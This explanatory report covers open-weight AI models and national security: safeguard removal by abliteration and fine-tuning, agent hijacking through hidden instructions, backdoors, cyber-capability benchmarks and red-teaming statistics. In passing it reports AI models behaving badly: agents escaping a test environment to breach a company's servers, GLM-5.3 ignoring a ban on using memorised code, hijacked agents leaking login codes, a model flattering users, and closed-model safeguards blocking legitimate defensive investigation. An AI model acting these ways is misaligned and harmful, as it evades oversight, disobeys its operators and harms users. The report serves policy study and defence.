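# Security standards, benchmarks and red-teaming for open-weight AI models as national security measures

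## What are open-weight models, and why do they raise national security questions?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. The companies behind the best-known commercial chatbots, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, instead keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Open-weight models have spread fast. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a US service that routes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Governments worry about what hostile users could do with such models, and about what could happen to businesses and agencies that come to depend on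 them.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into small units called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Repeating that step produces an answer. In symbols, the model is f(x; θ), where x is the input, f is the architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations) and θ is the weights, often many billions of numbers. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave very differently.

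Developers set a model's weights by training it. They start from random values, run the model on examples, measure how far its predictions fall from the right answers (the loss, L) and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights and η is the step size. Training a leading model takes trillions of tokens and a large data centre. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with far fewer examples, to adapt it to a language, a company's documents or a style of answering. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in 2024 that customising a model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and expected the difference to grow.

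### Open source, open weights and hosted access

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Programmers can read, correct and rebuild published source code, but weights are arrays of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Most developers also withhold the training data and code that produced the weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats openness as a range, from models released with code, data and weights to models released with weights alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that "open source" overstates how transparent the releases are, since users cannot reproduce a model from its weights. Users also cannot check what went into the model, which matters to anyone worried about sabotage.

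Licences offer little protection because developers have few means of enforcing them once a model runs on someone else's computer. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban on military use.

When a developer hosts a model, it keeps control of it. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel between programs), and the developer's machines compute the answers. The developer can inspect these exchanges, block them, close accounts or change the model for everyone. When some customers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic banned and reported their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could do this partly because it runs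 the system.

Developers may also host their open-weight models, so users can either download the same model or reach it through an API. The choice affects privacy and can also affect test results. CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, downloaded a Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It cautioned that tests through the developer's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

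### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers protect models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is training the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a nerve agent. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns little harmful information. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

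Safeguards built into a model's weights are released with them, but external safeguards work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes external safeguards as trivial to disable but still worth releasing alongside a model. A content filter, for example, can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated abusers and save honest companies the work of building their own.

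A downloaded model includes its refusal training, but users may be able to bypass or remove it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks can work on both open and closed models, and they leave the weights unchanged. Tampering changes the model itself. Malicious fine-tuning trains the refusals away, and abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search phrase "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, because some safeguards can take more effort to remove than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper,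 O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and set the more modest aim of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

### Changed at will, used unseen, never recalled

Users can alter a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation), removing some of the weights (pruning) or merging it with other models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

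The developer cannot tell who runs a copy of the model or for what purpose, and cannot trace an incident back to a user. It also cannot force anyone to install a fix, so if testers find a flaw in a popular base model, the correction reaches only the downstream developers who choose to install it.

Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them, though they can release a closed model's weights at any time. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not retrieve those copies. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models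 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so there was no central download page to close.

This freedom has practical limits. The largest models need substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Similarly, NTIA said that takedown requests are more likely to work against a huge model in a commercial data centre than against a small one on a laptop. The UK AI Security Institute adds that halting downloads can slow the spread of a harmful model but cannot reverse it.

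### The main developers in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. When two US House committees opened an inquiry in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is also a leading developer. CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026, and about as capable as a closed American model from six months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

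The American companies OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer open-weight models alongside closed or more restricted ones. The two committee chairmen concluded in November 2026 that the United States still lacked open-weight models that matched Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### Two different threats

Public debate tends to run together two dangers that call for different remedies.

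One is hostile use, in which an adversary runs the model against somebody else. A criminal group might have it write malware, or a terrorist might ask it for help with a pathogen. The developer's nationality hardly matters, since an attacker can use an American model as readily as a Chinese one. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The record looks different for cybercrime and fraud. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, found that most documented criminal activity had so far involved closed models. But the companies that run closed models can watch for abuse and publish what they find, while nobody holds equivalent logs for downloaded weights. The published cases therefore probably understate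 the open-weight share, though it is hard to know by how much.

The other danger is exploited reliance: an adversary harms the people or agencies who use the model themselves. It can happen in several ways:

- **Manipulation.** An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and files, may read a message in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and carry them out. This is agent hijacking, and the attacker need have no connection with the developer.
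- **Sabotage.** A developer, or somebody who redistributes a modified copy, could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on.
- **Built-in bias.** A model may reproduce the political line or the censorship rules of the state where its developer works. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, raise the prospect of political assumptions embedded for decades in software that governments, militaries, hospitals and banks use.

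There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage than of companies relying on these models. The House chairmen warned that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary security evaluations might miss them. Uren called that part of their report "a bit handwavy" because hard-to-detect flaws are a problem with any AI system.

The distinction between hostile use and exploited reliance matters for policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing against cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument is sound for hostile use, but it does not refute the case for the narrower ban that the House chairmen proposed, on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure,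 because that ban is meant to limit exploited reliance. Nor does preventing hostile use necessarily prevent exploited reliance, since a model with no knowledge of pathogens could still contain a backdoor.

### What governments and companies gain

Cost is the main consideration for many firms. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use both through an API, though that comparison excludes the cost of running a model privately. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Firms also value being able to adapt the models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

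Private hosting is a security benefit because a hospital, bank or ministry can run the model on its own premises, offline if necessary, and keep its data from the developer. Independent inspection is also a benefit, since researchers outside the company can examine the model's internal activity, test the developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools an adversary would have. They lack the training data, however, so their inspection reveals much less than reading source code would.

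Open-weight models can be useful for cyber defense. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigators needed to reverse-engineer the intrusion, but the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models instead.

Episodes like this support the case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 2026 open letter. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signers concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Amodei doubts that broad access will always favour defence, especially in biology, and whether governments should restrict releases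 remains disputed. Washington and Beijing also see benefits in openness. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan credited open models with "geostrategic value", and Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for more open-source collaboration.

### The 2024 American review

The US government made its first thorough attempt to weigh these benefits and risks in 2024, when NTIA reported under an executive order from President Biden. The agency assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. It counted a danger only if that danger was greater than the one from closed models, the one from other technologies such as search engines, and the one from weights already in circulation. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe system did not make it wise to release another.

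NTIA found that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights. That evidence came mostly from models already released and was of little use for judging future ones. NTIA recognized that proof of a serious danger might arrive only after the dangerous model was public. President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, and models have since become far more capable. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, but the timing problem remains and is the main reason to test a model before releasing its weights.

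### Standards, benchmarks and red-teaming

A standard sets out what a developer or buyer should do. Tse and colleagues' framework, which the Beijing-based group Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, is a standard aimed mainly at hostile use. Under it, developers should act at lower levels of dangerous capability when they plan an open-weight release, because they will have no later controls to fall back on. Rules for users address exploited reliance. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, told the House investigators that it checks downloaded model files against cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal any alteration), allows only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted.

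A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses both ExploitBench and a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model must complete a chain of 32 steps. Both measure capability for hostile use. Other benchmarks can measure weaknesses that endanger users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

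Red-teaming tests a model against an opponent who adapts, rather than with fixed tasks. To study agent hijacking, CAISI places a model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hides malicious instructions among them. An automated system then tries successive attacks to find those that work best on that model, and CAISI records how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. That test concerns exploited reliance, but red teams can also study hostile use, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and went ahead with the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this episode in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* because OpenAI judged the result by its own internal framework, without outside oversight.

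## How close are open-weight models to the most dangerous hacking and weapons skills?

In hacking, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. By September 2026, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because of the model's hacking ability. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical weapons. These judgements come from capability benchmarks, whose scores are easy to misread without knowing how testers produce them.

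### How testers measure hacking skill

One of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) two kinds of test is a set of narrow cyber tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation or cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open and closed models on 70 of these tasks. Eighteen suit somebody with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is its average success rate.

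"The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range, tests whether a model can link such skills in one long attack. Its network has about 20 machines in four segments, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts inside the network. It makes ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and the testers record how far it gets on average and how often it finishes.

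ExploitBench tests a more specialised skill, turning a known flaw into an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). For each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. CAISI allowed 300 messages per flaw. Sixteen flags mark the model's progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of all 656 flags (41 × 16) that the model captures, and a model can capture many of them without completing a full exploit.

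### The results from summer 2026

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed most like them, and measured the lag as the time between release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

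Because the institute has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, it treats the range result as the weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The reason is unclear. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber work.

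The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

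CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model to be as skilled at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and much less skilled than the strongest closed models. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, a set of hard "capture the flag" security puzzles, it solved 39.3 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

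Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in the days before its weights were due to be released. In their tests, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the range in one run out of ten. But its ExploitBench score came entirely from the intermediate stages. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

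K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The two institutes had to use versions of the closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, because the public versions might have refused.

### How much one success in ten establishes

K3 completed the whole range unaided once in ten runs, so it can do it, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. For one success in ten independent runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would finish at least once in ten runs about 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), and a model with a true rate of 30 percent would finish at most once about 15 percent of the time.

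The comparison with closed models is similarly imprecise. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's results from May, when GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. With so few attempts, one success and three successes don't show a difference in ability. Six successes are stronger evidence, but two equally able models would show a gap as large as one to six about 6 percent of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it counts a run that fails at step 25 for more than one that fails at step 5.

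A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can repeat the attempt. If K3's true rate were 10 percent, 22 independent runs would give it a 90 percent chance of finishing at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A failed run in the simulation uses up only tokens, but on a real network it could alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

### Merging many tests into one score

CAISI also wants to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. For this it uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, where neither the ability of the students nor the difficulty of the questions is known in advance. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

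pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The fit accounts for the difficulty of the tests, so a model that took only hard tests is not penalised for its low raw score.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task 50 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91 percent of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10 percent of the time, the stronger model succeeds about 53 percent of the time. On an easy task, the success rate might rise only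 from 90 percent to about 99. The same lead in ability can therefore look large or small, depending on which tasks a tester chooses.

The method's weakness is that it reduces hacking skill to one number, which implies that two models of equal ability will do about equally well on every test. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are within three points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive. CAISI chose the method because it is simple and predicts results well, which makes it reasonable for estimating a trend but less so for judging a single AI model. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3's score a wider margin of error than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

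### GLM-5.3 and the autumn measurements

K3 had failed to complete any browser exploit, but that result was out of date as a guide to open-weight models within weeks of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which the model built end-to-end exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within what chance would produce. In a second Anthropic test, which required full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of tasks, Mythos on 6 percent and K3 on none, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*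 (Tom's Hardware).

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for regulation, so its findings are worth checking against others, and two government assessments broadly support them. CAISI said on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

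Some of the autumn work went beyond fixed benchmarks. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. The research group Epoch AI studied the period between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. In October, its *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

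Longer attacks remain harder for open models. The security firm Irregular tests models on scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model must choose its own route through a network and recover from failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one, in August. Among closed models, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, though the sets were not identical. This evidence suggests that open models have nearly caught up with the spring's best closed model at building single exploits but remain far behind the autumn's best at carrying out whole operations.

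A test by the evaluation company Vals seems to show a smaller gap. Vals built two simulated company networks, and in the harder one the model had to compromise one company to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a Wired report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The OpenAI model is available only to approved users. An attempt with it cost $17 to $46, compared with $2 to $3 for the DeepSeek model.

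The gap is wider on the harder network than on average. OpenAI's model met 27 of its 31 objectives (87 percent) and DeepSeek met 21 (68 percent). If the overall figures weight the two networks equally, DeepSeek must have scored slightly higher on the easier one, at roughly 78 percent to 75. So the models look about equal on a task both can manage, but OpenAI's does better when the attack is longer. Irregular's scenarios and The Last Ones show the same pattern. However, two networks are a small sample, and a share of objectives met cannot be converted into a lag in months.

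### Why the estimates differ

Lyptus Research, another safety research firm, estimated how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as closed models can at the same date.

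| Tester | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | combined cyber score | about 4 months |
| CAISI, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | cyber assessment | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | several | length of task | 5.7 months |

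CAISI and Epoch AI differ by two or three months on how far behind the same model is, probably in large part because they use different tests. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos Preview, released four months earlier. Epoch's index combines many more results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes gathering about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits. A model that does unusually well on one benchmark will look further behind when the others are included. The two organisations also disagree on whether hacking is a relative strength of open models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking, whereas Epoch put the general lag at four months in May and the cyber lag at six to seven in October.

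Public tests tend to make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of various abilities on the forum site GreaterWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but on a private software engineering test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. ExploitBench is public, and so are the source code and patches of V8.

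Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which can reveal a planted flaw when compared with the altered version. When Irregular forbade this in separate tests, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Help Net Security notes that closed models also rely on memory, so the effect does not necessarily favour open ones. Still, a high score may overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar code. Anthropic's search for unknown flaws is better evidence on that point, although skilled researchers were working with the model.

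Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. A test with a tight limit therefore partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. AISI checked for this by allowing 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

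Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, can change a score in the same way. It includes choosing prompts, tools and settings. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A determined attacker would do that tuning and could take their time with a downloaded copy.

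Refusals hardly distorted the comparison, even though a model scores nothing on a task it declines. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task but complied when AISI tried again, and GLM-5.2 never refused on ExploitBench. None of CAISI's capability scores for GLM-5.2 come from a copy with its refusals removed, but the model rarely refused anyway.

By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, so the suite can no longer measure how far ahead the leading models are. An open model that also solved nearly all of them would appear to have caught up, even if a real gap remained. This does not undermine the July result, which matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump, but it makes the narrow tasks less useful for the next comparison. AISI also cautions that the July lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

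GLM-5.2's official score on ExploitBench rose from 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report to 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later, a small example of how unstable such scores are. Neither report explains the change. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points, which puts the 95 percent interval at about 19.6 to 23.2, so a simple rerun is unlikely to account for all of it. The testers may have changed the software around the model, the settings or the scoring, all of which can vary between runs of ExploitBench. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software, while Z.ai's page for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, describes running it inside Anthropic's Claude Code and counting every capability the model achieved in any of three revisions. Whatever the cause, the sound comparison is between scores from the same report. K3 led GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint report, and using the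 earlier GLM-5.2 figure would make that lead almost eleven.

### Simulated networks and real ones

The ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers deliberately included a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one completion that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. That is a serious capability because many small organisations have such networks, but the result does not establish that K3 could get through a bank's defences.

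Open-weight models have helped find flaws in live networks. *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, by Metz, reports that the security company Tenzai won a contest on HackerOne with the help of Z.ai's open-weight models. Tenzai entered the three-month contest in the summer of 2026, and participants looked for flaws in networks run by government agencies, banks, airlines and others. But Tenzai's specialists had built a system around the models, and finding a flaw is only the start of an intrusion. The result is better evidence of what open models add to a skilled team than of what a novice could do with one.

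### Biology and chemistry

None of the lags above apply to weapons. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on general science, and it came close to the best closed models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 percent correctly and Mythos Preview 92.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On harder problems at the level of the international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview 83 percent.

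Knowledge of this kind is necessary for making a biological or chemical weapon, but far from sufficient. An attacker also has to obtain materials, carry out delicate procedures and work out why they fail, and multiple-choice questions don't test any of that. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them than American models did. But that test scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

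Hacking skills are easier to measure than biological or chemical weapons skills because a computer can check whether an exploit runs. To check advice about a pathogen, testers need experts to grade it or a laboratory to try it in, and the most realistic trials would themselves be dangerous. Testers can now say roughly when a dangerous hacking capability reaches open-weight models, but they cannot tell from general science scores whether a dangerous biological or chemical capability already has. The French non-profit SaferAI has also evaluated GLM-5.2, and its head, Henry Papadatos, told The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

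## How well do open-weight models resist manipulation as released?

Resistance varies widely among open-weight models. DeepSeek's 2025 models complied with almost every jailbroken request that US government testers sent them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack the same testers tried in July 2026, but it helped develop exploits without refusing once. These tests leave the weights unchanged, so they measure only how hard it is to misuse or deceive a model through text. Anyone who edits the weights can remove the refusals, so a good score doesn't mean the model's safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

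### Three measures and one score

Testers use three main measures. They send a model plainly harmful requests and count how many it answers. They repeat the requests with a jailbreak and count again. To measure agent hijacking, they count how often an agent working on an innocent task carries out an attacker's hidden instructions. The jailbreak results are mainly relevant to hostile use of a model, while the hijacking results are mainly relevant to attackers exploiting other people's reliance on it.

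The usual score is the attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attacks. But testers count attacks differently, so the same model could score 5 percent by one method and 90 percent by another. In an early test of DeepSeek R1, the networking company Cisco counted how many of 50 harmful requests had at least one working jailbreak that an automated search could find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divided the successes in a public hijacking contest by the total number of attempts. CAISI reports how often its best attack on each model works.

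The success rate against the same model can vary widely with the choice of attack. For example, a tester might try three attacks on each of ten scenarios and find that they succeed in two, five and one of them, respectively. The average success rate is 27 percent, but an attacker who knows which attack works best on this model would succeed in 50 percent of scenarios. If the successes all fall in different scenarios, an attacker who can try all three attacks would succeed in 80 percent.

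Choosing the best attack can also inflate the score by luck. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 10 percent, and a tester tries each on ten scenarios. If the results are independent, there is a roughly 90 percent chance that at least one attack will succeed three or more times, for an apparent success rate of at least 30 percent. Testers can avoid this inflation by choosing the attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another, where any real advantage it has will still count.

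CAISI found that attacks succeeded more often when they were tailored or repeated. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others, and the best one worked 81 percent of the time. In a separate experiment with five malicious tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked, so the model must have resisted some of the attacks consistently.

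### DeepSeek in September 2025

The first US government evaluation of this kind, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss). It found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

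TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports how often one type of attack worked, which a ratio such as 12 to 1 does not show. The attacker wanted the user's two-factor login codes, and DeepSeek R1 tried to send them in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models. A company that let an agent built on one of these models read outside email would be taking a serious risk with DeepSeek R1 and a smaller but real one with the American models.

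These results are not evidence that DeepSeek made its models weak on purpose. Insufficient safety training would explain them equally well. An agent that obeys hidden instructions will also obey them from anyone, including a criminal attacking DeepSeek's Chinese customers.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

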